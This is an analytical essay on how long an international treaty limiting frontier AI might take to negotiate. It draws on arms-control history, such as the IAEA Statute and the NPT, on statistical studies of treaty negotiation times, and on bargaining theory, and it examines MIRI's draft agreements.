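# How Long an International AI Treaty Would Take to Negotiate: Evidence from Arms Control

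## The stages of a treaty and the AI agreements in question

An international AI treaty would be a written agreement in which governments accept duties under international law about how they and the companies on their territory develop or use AI. No treaty yet limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Several groups have published drafts of one, which draw heavily on arms control, the agreements by which states restrict the making, holding or use of weapons, including nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The Montreal Protocol, a comparable agreement outside the military field, phased out gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The time these agreements took is the closest thing to evidence about how long an AI treaty would take, but the dates are easy to misread without knowing the stages a treaty goes through, from first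 suggestion to first inspection.

### From proposal to inspection

A treaty usually starts as a proposal from one government, made in a speech, a letter, or sometimes a full draft text. Other governments do not have to discuss it. Formal talks need a mandate, a decision by the states concerned to let their delegates negotiate on a stated subject. Two governments can settle a mandate in an exchange of letters, but a conference of many states can argue over one for years, because its wording tends to determine what the treaty may cover.

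Delegates then draft the text. Drafting ends with adoption, which South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines as the formal act that establishes a treaty's form and content. Signature follows, but it is not the final step for most large treaties. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, a state that signs subject to ratification has not yet consented to be bound. It has only shown that it is willing to continue the treaty-making process, and it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed a cap on AI training and then rushed through a forbidden training run before ratifying would arguably breach that duty, though inspectors would not yet have the right to check.

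In ratification, each state consents to be bound under its own law, commonly after a vote in its legislature. To move faster, a state can apply a treaty provisionally while it completes its domestic procedures, as United Nations guidance explains, but it can also end that arrangement unilaterally unless the treaty provides otherwise. A treaty enters into force, and so becomes legally binding, when its own conditions are met, such as a set number of ratifications. Even then, inspectors may not yet have been hired and trained, and the parties have to declare what they own before anyone can check the declarations.

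Suppose a government proposes a treaty on a new weapon in January 2030. Its rivals spend four years disputing whether to negotiate, and formal talks open under an agreed mandate in January 2034. Delegates sign the treaty in January 2035, the last required ratification comes in January 2038, and a new inspectorate makes its first visit in January 2040. An analyst could truthfully say that the treaty took one year from the opening of formal talks to signature, five years from the first proposal to signature, or ten years from the first proposal to the first inspection.

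Real treaties can also have different dates in different sources. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), one of the earlier drafts of an AI treaty, dates the NPT to 1968. A later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), dates it to 1970. Both dates are right, because states began signing the NPT in 1968 and it entered into force in 1970. The 2025 draft also dates START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear arsenals, to 1991, after nine years of "intermittent" negotiation, so it is unclear how much of that time delegates spent negotiating. Negotiating time in the strict sense runs from either the first written proposal or the first formal talks to signature,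 and a figure without a stated starting point is close to useless for comparison.

### Four kinds of AI agreement

The answer also depends on how much the agreement asks of its members. The proposals now in circulation range over four levels of ambition.

One of the more modest agreements would set up a standing channel for officials in one country to tell their counterparts about a dangerous AI failure or ask about something alarming. Scher and colleagues list hotlines between the American and Chinese governments among the steps that could start immediately. They also sketch a fuller version, with annual confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems and advance notice of major training runs. A channel doesn't limit what either country can build, and two ministries can set one up without a treaty.

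A political declaration goes a little further. It is a public promise about conduct, without legal force. Scher and colleagues' paper gives the example of a joint statement by the American and Chinese heads of state that neither country will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or election systems. Such a promise needs no ratification and takes effect when the leaders announce it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of military AI by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts non-binding instruments and even unspoken mutual restraint as successful arms control, provided that states actually hold back.

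A binding limit on frontier training, agreed between the United States and China alone, would be the first of these agreements to go through every stage from mandate to ratification. Its precedents are the American–Soviet missile treaties of the Cold War, in which each side checked the other without an international agency. Having only two parties helps, since CNAS finds that arms control is more feasible when fewer states must cooperate. The drawback is that developers in other countries could catch up. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that an American–Chinese deal without enforcement elsewhere would hold until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". If that is roughly right, the two countries would have about that long to bring in everyone else.

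The most ambitious agreement is a worldwide convention with its own inspection agency, modeled on the NPT and the IAEA. Governments would not necessarily act in order of ambition. In the staged path that Scher and colleagues describe, for example, the declaration comes before the channel.

### MIRI's draft

The most detailed public example of a worldwide AI agreement is the complete fifteen-article draft in a 2025 paper by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research organisation that believes superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods.

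The draft's main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³. Developers had already gone well past these limits when the draft appeared. The paper puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. To make secret training hard, the draft would also move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A separate article restricts research into better training methods, because such methods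 would otherwise let ever smaller runs produce dangerous models.

A Coalition Technical Body would do the routine checking. Before each training run in the monitored band could start, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve it. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would sit above the technical body and act only by consensus. Both countries would also keep watching each other with their own intelligence services.

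*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI published earlier on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer to a classic global convention. Under that draft, an International Superintelligence Agency carries out inspections and a conference of all parties sets policy. A council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, approves short-notice visits to suspected sites by majority vote. The 2025 text gives most of this power to two governments. That should make it quicker to conclude, because only two delegations have to agree. But other states may be slower to join, since a state outside the Council would have little say over rules that apply to its own data centres.

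Both MIRI texts leave many technical definitions and inspection procedures to annexes that nobody has written, which would affect how long negotiations take. Scher and colleagues also expect a real regime to arrive as several agreements, as the nuclear one did, citing the IAEA in 1956, the NPT in 1970 and START in 1991. Nobody planned those treaties as a series, so the 35 years between the first and last don't predict the timing for AI, but a government that wants "the treaty" may have to negotiate three or four agreements.

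One article seems likely to cause long arguments in any negotiation. It allows members to use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a state that tries to build superintelligence, even if that state never joined. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and the same sentence appears in the version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published in conference proceedings that July. Their staged path towards the agreement, from joint declaration through notifications to negotiated limits, has no dates.

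### Pause, moratorium and interim freeze

Writers on AI use these words almost interchangeably, which hides differences that matter for timing. A pause is a halt or deliberate slowing of frontier AI development for any reason, including a company's own decision to stop a training run or a treaty that stops the whole industry.

A moratorium is a halt that one or more states declare without a treaty. It can begin the day it is announced and end just as abruptly, because other states have no legal right to enforce it. An interim freeze is a temporary written agreement to hold an activity at its present level while the parties negotiate a fuller one. The best-known example is the 1972 SALT I accords, which stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from adding strategic missile launchers. A freeze also takes negotiation, but usually less than the treaty meant to follow it.

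On these definitions, MIRI's agreement is a full treaty of unlimited duration, not a moratorium or a freeze. It would bring about a very long pause, and its cap would keep new training below the present level. The 2023 draft uses the term "global moratorium", but it would work through a treaty, so it is also a pause by treaty.

### Whether weapons treaties are a fair comparison

Most writers who want to know how states might control AI turn first to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. The comparison is attractive because both technologies promise great benefits and could harm whole societies, and because the rivalry between the United States and China resembles the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Advanced chips, like fissile material, also come from few suppliers, and inspectors can count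 them. In the MIRI drafts, chip consolidation follows START and challenge inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Critics, whose arguments Hatz collects, answer that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Private companies do much of the research, the systems are digital and hard to detect, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, concedes much of this while arguing for a treaty. He says that companies own AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, and that there is no agreement that AI is dangerous as there is about nerve gas. He also notes that the market for ozone-destroying gases was around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, while Nvidia's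 shares were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. The ratio means little because the first figure measures sales and the second stock-market value, but there is surely far more money in AI than there ever was in refrigerants and spray cans.

Hatz defends the analogy on grounds that don't require close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing strategic rivalry and warnings about what fails, such as the rejected American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. It also makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. The defense is persuasive for those uses, but estimating how many years an AI treaty would take is a different one. Past treaties can serve as a reference class for that estimate only if they are like an AI treaty in whatever determines how long negotiations last.

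Private ownership probably lengthens the process, because a government has to win over, or overrule, companies that know more about the technology than its own officials do. Civilian value probably does too, and it is why CNAS thinks an outright ban on military AI is infeasible, though CNAS leaves room for limits on particular uses. CNAS also finds that military value weighs most heavily against restraint, and that many successful bans cover weapons that were not especially effective. Scher counters that rivals should find an uncontrollable superintelligence easier to give up than nuclear weapons, because it would destroy its builder along with everyone else, whereas a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage. This argument would persuade only leaders who believe superintelligence poses that danger, and Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried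 enough.

The record is also biased. CNAS observes that arms control is the exception among states and that most military competition goes on without it. A list of signed treaties leaves out the proposals that never became treaties, so an average taken from it will make negotiation look faster and more likely to succeed than it is.

AI progress could make a treaty's computation thresholds outdated before it is signed, a problem nuclear negotiators hardly faced. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. If that pace held through a five-year negotiation, a threshold that was right on the first day would be about 240 times too high by signing. A limit on missile launchers does not become outdated that quickly. MIRI's draft lets the technical body's director change the thresholds immediately in an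 emergency, for thirty days, after which the Executive Council must approve. But that power begins only when the agreement is in force, so delegates would have to keep revising the thresholds themselves during the talks.

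## What studies of many treaties show about negotiating time

The simplest way to estimate how long a treaty will take is to average over past treaties. A few economists and political scientists have collected the dates of a hundred or more agreements and looked for factors that accompany shorter or longer talks. Much of this work concerns trade, where governments repeatedly sign similar agreements, and none of the main studies is about arms control alone, so the averages are weak evidence about AI. The patterns probably carry over better, since they concern features of any negotiation, such as the number of parties and how long the deal is meant to last.

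### Two or three years, on average

Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), timed 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched newspapers and newswires for the dates when governments announced that talks would begin and that they had reached a deal. The gap averaged 28 months but varied widely. It only approximates formal negotiating time, because it starts before the first formal session and ends some weeks or months before signature, while lawyers are still finalizing the text.

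The main source for agreements on all kinds of subjects is a database that Gilligan and Simonelli introduced in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) because hardly anyone had collected such data. It covers 170 agreements among several states and records how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, a forecast based partly on Simonelli's data, uses averages of 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945 and 3.2 years for security agreements that a great power proposed, both counted from the start of negotiations to signature.

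Even well-documented talks are hard to date. Moser and Rose's paper gives 22 months for the Dillon Round of world trade talks in the early 1960s, but their own summary of the paper gives 10 months, using figures from other economists.

### More parties, deeper commitments

To find out what lengthens talks, Moser and Rose used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical statistics. It estimates the chance that something happens at a given moment if it hasn't happened yet. In a medical trial that might be a relapse, and here it is a deal. The model has the form

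h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline chance that varies over time, each x is a feature of the negotiation, and each β measures how strongly that feature raises or lowers the chance.

For the logarithm of the number of parties, β is about −0.64, so doubling the number of parties cuts the chance of a deal at any moment by about 36% (2^−0.64 ≈ 0.64). If that chance stayed constant over time, doubling the number of parties would make the talks last about 56% longer. Having parties from more than one region of the world halves the chance of a deal. Rich countries and countries that trade a lot relative to their income finish faster, though these effects are weaker. Population size, the income gap between the parties, and the participation of the United States or the European Union made no measurable difference.

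World trade rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also generally took longer as more governments took part. In 1947, 23 governments needed six months. The Uruguay Round, with 123, took 91 months, and the Doha Round, with 153, was still unfinished after more than ten years when Moser and Rose wrote. But later rounds also took on harder subjects, such as farm subsidies, and eight completed rounds are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of difficulty, so Moser and Rose turned to regional agreements.

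Difficulty itself seems to lengthen negotiations. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* links deeper trade agreements, meaning those that reach further into domestic policy, with longer negotiation and ratification. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 trade negotiations and found that democracies negotiate more slowly when an agreement demands much more than they have accepted in earlier ones. Trade negotiators can copy clauses from their last treaty, but nearly every clause of a treaty on frontier AI would be new to every party, so by this evidence it would be slow to negotiate.

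Negotiating time also varied with who made the first proposal in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011), a study of 168 multilateral agreements. When an intergovernmental organisation such as the United Nations made the first proposal, security talks lasted longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. This doesn't show that an AI proposal from the United Nations would be slower to negotiate than one from Washington. International organisations may tend to put forward the security proposals that no great power wants to sponsor, and those would be slow whoever made them. The study found a correlation among agreements that states did reach, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

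### Why a lasting deal takes longer to agree

The finding most relevant to the design of an AI treaty is that agreements without an expiry date took twice as long to bargain as those that had one or were short-term for some other reason. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) timed the bargaining phase of a random sample of agreements on different subjects. It concludes that negotiators can choose between a quick deal and a durable one. The difference could also arise because governments put expiry dates on subjects that are easy or urgent to begin with, in which case adding a date to a hard treaty wouldn't save much time.

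The result at least has a theory behind it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce but harder to reach. Political scientists already thought that such states cooperate more easily, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepted this but pointed out that states must first agree on which deal to enforce, and each side prefers different terms. If a treaty will last for decades, so will the advantage of favourable terms, which gives each side more reason to hold out for them.

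A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how this works. Two governments would both rather have either of two possible deals than none, but each prefers a different one, and each waits for the other to give in. Over the life of the deal, the better terms are worth D more than the worse ones. Each year without a deal costs each side c. (Fearon also lets the two sides' costs differ and makes distant gains count for less than near ones.)

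A government that holds out loses c for each year it waits and gains D if its rival gives in first. If the rival were likely to give in at a yearly rate above c/D, the government would never concede, and if the rate were below c/D, it would do better to concede at once. A standoff can therefore continue only if the rate is exactly c/D, and the same reasoning applies to the other side. Since either side may give in, agreement comes at a rate of 2c/D a year, and the expected delay is D/(2c) years.

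Suppose the better terms are worth 1 a year and c is also 1. A five-year deal then has D = 5 and an expected delay of 2.5 years. A twenty-year deal has D = 20 and an expected delay of ten. Halving c doubles both delays:

| Life of the deal | Cost of delay to each side, per year | Expected delay | Chance of agreement within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 2.5 years | 86% |
| 20 years | 1 | 10 years | 39% |
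| 5 years | 0.5 | 5 years | 63% |
| 20 years | 0.5 | 20 years | 22% |

The units are arbitrary, so these delays are not forecasts, but their proportions hold in any units. Anything that reduces each side's yearly loss from waiting, possibly including a pause in AI development, lengthens the expected delay in proportion. Over the expected delay, the two sides together lose 2c a year, which adds up to D, the whole value of the better terms. Both would do better on average if they settled the terms by a coin toss on the first day.

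In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 1 more per year, leaders discount future gains by 10% a year, and each side loses 5 for every year without agreement. The total advantage of the better deal over an indefinite future is then 10, and the chance of agreement within one year is about 63%. This fits the simplified formula, which gives an expected delay of 10 / (2 × 5), or one year. He adds that this is the least efficient outcome the model allows. In others, one side may give in at the very start, and the average delay is shorter.

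The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals, whereas real governments can compromise between them. In models where governments can propose any split and know each other's limits, they typically agree at once. When they don't know each other's limits, theorists get conflicting answers, and in some models a government still holds out for a long time to prove that it can. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory doesn't settle the matter. He also lists causes of delay other than holding out, including complexity, scientific disagreement and the time it takes to build a coalition at home. All of these would affect an AI treaty.

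### What the model means for AI

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, so on both the theory and the evidence of Bearce and colleagues it belongs among the agreements that are slower to negotiate. But much depends on c, how much leaders think they lose from a year without a treaty. If both governments believed that each year of uncontrolled AI development carried a real risk of catastrophe, c would be very large and they should settle quickly. For a government that thinks it is winning the race, c may be close to zero.

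Fearon thinks something like this happened in the 1950s. In a June 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not "cheaply" give up the bargaining power this gave it. Dulles knew the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to find it unbearable first. An American official who trusts in a lasting lead in advanced chips could reason the same way about China, and a Chinese official who expects to close the gap also has a reason to wait.

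Deadlines can break a standoff if both sides believe they will hold. In the GATT's Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American administration's negotiating authority from Congress expired. Fearon notes that deadlines negotiators set for themselves had little effect. In the Uruguay Round, even deadlines set by Congress stopped working, and the parties let three of them pass.

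The number of parties has a less obvious effect in this theory than in Moser and Rose's data. A state that holds out in a large negotiation risks the others making a deal without it, which should make it more willing to compromise. But this pressure applies only to states the others can do without. A worldwide AI treaty could go ahead without most of its possible members, but not without the United States or China, so the two governments with the most at stake would also be the freest to hold out.

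### The negotiations missing from the data

Moser and Rose, Simonelli, and Bearce and colleagues all count only agreements that governments concluded, which makes negotiation look faster than it is. The simplified model gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose many negotiations each have an expected delay of ten years, and a researcher collects every agreement reached in the first ten. About 37% of the negotiations would still be going on and would be left out. The rest would have taken 4.2 years on average, less than half the true average.

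Researchers can correct for this with a Cox model, which can include unfinished cases, recorded as "no deal after so many months", just as a medical study includes patients who are still well when it ends. Moser and Rose drew their sample from signed agreements that governments had reported to the World Trade Organization, so they had no such cases to include. A trade negotiation that collapsed after fifteen years would not affect their 28-month average. This bias is probably at least as strong in arms control, where many proposals have failed. Uppsala University's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, part of a collection that has grown since 2024, may eventually allow a better test if it also tracks failed talks.

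A second bias arises because some talks never begin. Lechner and Wüthrich found that countries are more likely to open trade negotiations with partners whose earlier agreements resemble their own, so the sample leans towards easy cases. Fearon argues that leaders who expect that no deal could be monitored have no reason to bargain seriously, so they either stay away or use the talks for propaganda. He cites the American attitude to arms control in the 1950s as an example. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained seriously over strategic missiles only after reconnaissance satellites let each side count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. Measuring negotiating time from the start of formal talks leaves out the years before the two governments could check on each other.

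## The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: what was deferred and what caused delay

Averages over past treaties leave out failed negotiations, including the first in nuclear diplomacy. From 1946 to 1948, governments discussed an American plan for international control of atomic energy but reached no agreement. President Eisenhower made a much narrower proposal to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, which led to the IAEA. A little over 34 months later, on 26 October 1956, 70 states signed the agency's Statute. The NPT, which required most of its members to do without nuclear weapons, took six years and seven months from the UN resolution that called for it to signature on 1 July 1968.

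OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that work on superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, and the idea has circulated since. The 34 months suggest that an "IAEA for AI" could be negotiated quickly, but how encouraging the comparison is depends on what governments had agreed to by October 1956.

### The plan that failed

In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council members and Canada. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal worked out what the United States should propose to it. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's official history, the committee did not believe that inspections would be enough while governments ran their own nuclear industries. It wanted an international authority to own or run every dangerous activity, including the reactors that make plutonium. Bernard Baruch,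 the financier who presented the plan that June, added that the authority must be able to punish violators and that no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the authority was working.

Within a week the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of the ban taking effect, and the commission would then turn to controls. Each government wanted the other's concession first. Stalin had also already ordered a Soviet bomb, and he was unlikely to accept an authority that could punish the Soviet Union despite its veto.

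Goldschmidt (2006) describes what followed in *When the IAEA was born*. He advised the French diplomats at the time and later led France's delegation at the conference that founded the IAEA. Baruch forced a vote on 30 December 1946 and won it ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The first Soviet reactor had started up four days earlier. Western experts then spent 1947 refining a plan that had no chance of Soviet support. They held many meetings on whether uranium still in the ground would belong to the authority, but never studied the period in which the United States would hand over its weapons, which was surely the hardest part. In 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission reported an impasse.

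In June 1947 the Soviet government proposed reporting and inspection of national nuclear programmes. Fischer compares this to the system that states accepted in the NPT twenty years later, except that the Soviet version would have covered the two superpowers as well. The United States and its allies rejected the offer as inadequate, though it looks better in hindsight. Still, Fischer doubts that Stalin would have taken up any American approach, so a longer negotiation would probably have failed too.

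Among AI proposals, MIRI's drafts come closest to Baruch's plan. Like that plan, the earlier draft would let a majority overrule a great power on inspections. The 2025 draft in effect gives the American and Chinese governments a veto each. That should be easier for them to accept, but it lets either one block action against itself.

### Eisenhower asks for less

Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor) to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for peaceful uses, above all electricity. He hoped that these contributions would gradually shrink the arsenals. Before the talks began, he had dropped worldwide inspection, the most difficult subject of 1946. He saw this as an advantage because governments could start the scheme without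 the "mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at such inspection.

The Soviet government tied talks on the agency to a ban on using nuclear weapons. According to the US State Department's internal *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), which follows the diplomatic notes one by one, Moscow agreed in January 1954 to discuss the agency only if every second meeting dealt with an unconditional ban. In April the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that governments would have to accept the ban before they negotiated on peaceful uses of nuclear energy at all. The United States refused because it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack on its allies, and American officials argued that a ban on paper alone might tempt an aggressor.

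Molotov also had a sound technical objection. Reactors that produce electricity also produce material for bombs, so an agency that spread reactors would spread the means of making weapons. Fischer quotes Gerard Smith, an American official who had to explain to Dulles that Molotov understood this better than Dulles did. When Soviet officials asked how the United States would prevent the spread, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found".

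Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts thirteen documents that the two governments exchanged from January to September 1954. At the end, the Soviet government was willing to keep talking but had not given up its condition.

### Going ahead without Moscow

By then the United States had stopped waiting for the Soviet Union. In May 1954, and more formally in July, it told the Soviet government that it felt free to create the agency with other interested countries, and that the Soviets could join whenever they liked. Over the summer American officials brought in Britain and Canada, then France and the main uranium producers: Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. Dulles announced the plan at the UN on 23 September and hoped the agency would start work the next year.

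On 29 November 1954 the Soviet government dropped its condition that talks on peaceful uses wait for a pledge against using nuclear weapons, though it still wanted the pledge. Goldschmidt, however, recalls that the Soviet Union was still making the agency depend on a weapons agreement at the end of 1954. The State Department's account is probably more reliable, because it was written from the notes themselves two years later. But the Soviet government did not commit itself to joining the talks until 18 July 1955, when it also offered 50 kilograms of fissile material.

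The American tactic may have caused the Soviet change of position. The timing fits, and in the November note Soviet officials complained about how the agency would report to the UN, which meant they were now arguing about the design of an institution they had previously refused to discuss. Both superpowers were also competing to offer reactors to poorer countries, and the Soviet Union would have gained little by leaving the new agency to its rival. But Stalin had died in March 1953, and Fischer thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable in his last years. A general thaw might have brought the Soviet Union in without the threat, perhaps more slowly.

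A bank meant to shrink both arsenals made little sense without Soviet deposits, so in November 1954 the American ambassador to the UN suggested that the agency might act as a clearing house, passing on requests for material without holding any. The United States could go ahead alone only because it was willing to create an agency with a smaller role.

That limits what AI negotiators can learn from it. The United States and its allies could set up a body that shares safety research or gives members access to computing power, and invite China to join later. A cap on training would be harder to start without China, because Scher and colleagues guess that Chinese developers outside it could catch up with American ones within months.

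### Eight states, then twelve, then 82

The American negotiator, Morehead Patterson, wanted the agency to exist as soon as possible, so he sought a statute that set out a broad framework and general principles and left the agency to solve any detailed problem that might delay its creation. American, British and Canadian officials wrote the first draft, which provided for inspection in broad terms but did not list it among the agency's functions.

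The eight-state group argued mostly about who would sit on the agency's Board of Governors. All eight wanted permanent seats. The drafters considered giving votes in proportion to contributions, but experts told them contributions were too hard to value. They settled on a compromise and sent the draft to 84 governments on 22 August 1955.

The eight had planned to collect comments, revise the text and then open it for other governments to sign. In the General Assembly that autumn, many governments objected that they had no real say. *The Cold War, the developing world*, a history of the talks that draws on archives in several countries, argues that many developing countries feared a form of "atomic colonialism". It also finds that uranium producers and future recipients of aid often formed rival blocs, while the Americans and Soviets at times got along strikingly well. The eight gave way.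 They promised a conference of all prospective members and invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to help revise the draft before it met.

The twelve delegations met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. In his report to Dulles, the American delegate, Wadsworth (1956), called the Board of Governors the most difficult issue. The delegates adjourned on 21 March and bargained over the Board's seats in private for the next four weeks, more than half of the meeting. India finally produced a formula that combined technical qualifications with geography. The United States reluctantly accepted a larger Board of 23 members, and Wadsworth reassured Dulles that at least 13 of them could be counted on to work with Washington. All twelve delegations then voted for the whole text, though four recorded reservations. The Soviet delegate had suggested the final vote so that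 they could announce a unanimous result.

The stages add up as follows, with each one running from the end of the one before:

| Stage | Ended | Length | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American–Soviet notes | 29 November 1954 | 12 months | Soviet demand for a ban on use |
| Eight-state draft | 22 August 1955 | 9 months | Seats on the Board |
| Comments and new members | 27 February 1956 | 6 months | Who could take part in drafting |
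| Twelve-state meeting | 18 April 1956 | 2 months | Seats on the Board |
| Invitations and full conference | 26 October 1956 | 6 months | Control of plutonium |

The division is approximate because the eight-state work overlapped with the end of the note exchange. Negotiators spent roughly a third of the time on a demand that the Soviet government eventually dropped, and about as much on admitting more states to the drafting and the signing. Proceeding with a small group saved less time than it first seemed to, because the excluded states had to be brought in anyway.

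### The conference that nearly failed

The full conference opened at UN headquarters on 20 September 1956. In June the organisers had set a target of finishing by 24 October, according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press (*Atomic Energy Control*, 1956), and they nearly met it. The rules helped, because an amendment needed a two-thirds majority, which protected the draft from most changes. Even so, Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, report in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that about half of the amendments that came to a vote passed. Many of these strengthened the General Conference, where every member has a seat.

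The serious dispute was over Article XII, on safeguards. The draft gave the agency the right to decide what happened to plutonium from any reactor it had helped with, and to take custody of any plutonium the owner did not need for approved purposes. Homi Bhabha, who led the Indian delegation, said this would give the agency too much control over a country that came to depend on nuclear power. Other critics likened safeguards to colonialism, because the nuclear powers would never need the agency's help and so would never have to accept its inspectors.

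The United States refused to concede much. On 19 October, the day set for the vote, the Soviet Union sided with India. Goldschmidt and his Swiss colleague feared a deadlock or a narrow American win, so they proposed an amendment letting a country keep as much plutonium as it judged necessary for its research and for reactors it had or was building. The American delegation asked for 48 hours, and Dulles and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission considered the amendment. After discussions on Sunday, the Americans, British, Canadians and Indians all accepted it. The conference adopted Article XII unanimously the next day and the whole Statute on 23 October.

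This was the only part of the safeguards system that negotiators tried to settle in the treaty itself, and it nearly caused the conference to fail. That is fairly good evidence that deferring the rest saved time.

The IAEA Statute provides for inspectors, accounts of fissile material and penalties, but it left the Board to write the procedures. These included how often inspectors would visit a plant and how much missing material would count as a violation. Experts from six countries had met in Geneva in August 1955 to discuss how to detect diversion of fissile material, but neither superpower brought concrete proposals. Some American officials doubted that effective safeguards were technically possible.

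The Statute also did not commit members to accepting inspection. The US State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), which contains the text approved by the twelve states, applies safeguards only to materials and help that the agency provides or supervises, and to other arrangements if the parties request it. Fischer says that a state that joined had only one legal duty, to pay its share of the costs. Many of the 70 signatories could sign easily because they gave up nothing.

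### The NPT and the question of nuclear sharing

The clause that let states ask for safeguards became important in the 1960s, when the two superpowers agreed that other states should accept them. Bechhoefer and Stein had seen in 1957 that the agency could use the clause to take on universal safeguards if the great powers ever agreed.

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that already contained the basic bargain, under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them and other states would not make or acquire them. Neither superpower submitted a full draft treaty to an international forum until August 1965, when the United States did so at the disarmament talks in Geneva. The Soviet Union presented its own draft to the General Assembly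 that September.

The two drafts differed mainly over nuclear sharing, NATO's practice of giving members without nuclear weapons a part in its nuclear defence. The United States had promoted a Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 ships with 200 nuclear missiles that several allies would own and crew together. It hoped that a share in this fleet would satisfy West Germany, which might otherwise want its own bomb. Soviet leaders said the fleet would put a German finger on the trigger. The American draft banned the transfer of weapons to the national control of a non-nuclear state, but left room for an alliance fleet as long as an existing nuclear power kept a veto. The Soviet draft would have forbidden both the fleet and existing arrangements under which allied forces trained to use American warheads in wartime.

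The dispute lasted until late 1966. President Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to accept the fleet in December 1964, but West Germany still hoped for something like it and American officials did not want to rule it out. In the autumn of 1966, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko began to look for wording that both could accept, and their negotiators agreed on it by December. The treaty would ban the transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out the fleet, but it did not prohibit keeping American warheads in allied countries under American control, or consulting within NATO about their use. American officials told their allies that the treaty allowed whatever it did not forbid. They showed this interpretation to Soviet officials, who did not object.

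Five years passed between the Irish resolution and this compromise, and settling the rest of the treaty took another nineteen months. The dispute over nuclear sharing accounts for only part of those five years. Until August 1963 the same governments were busy with a treaty on nuclear tests, and China's first explosion in October 1964 made both superpowers more eager to stop other countries from getting the bomb. But from the first drafts in 1965 to the end of 1966, nuclear sharing divided them more than any other issue, and the quarrel over the fleet had begun earlier.

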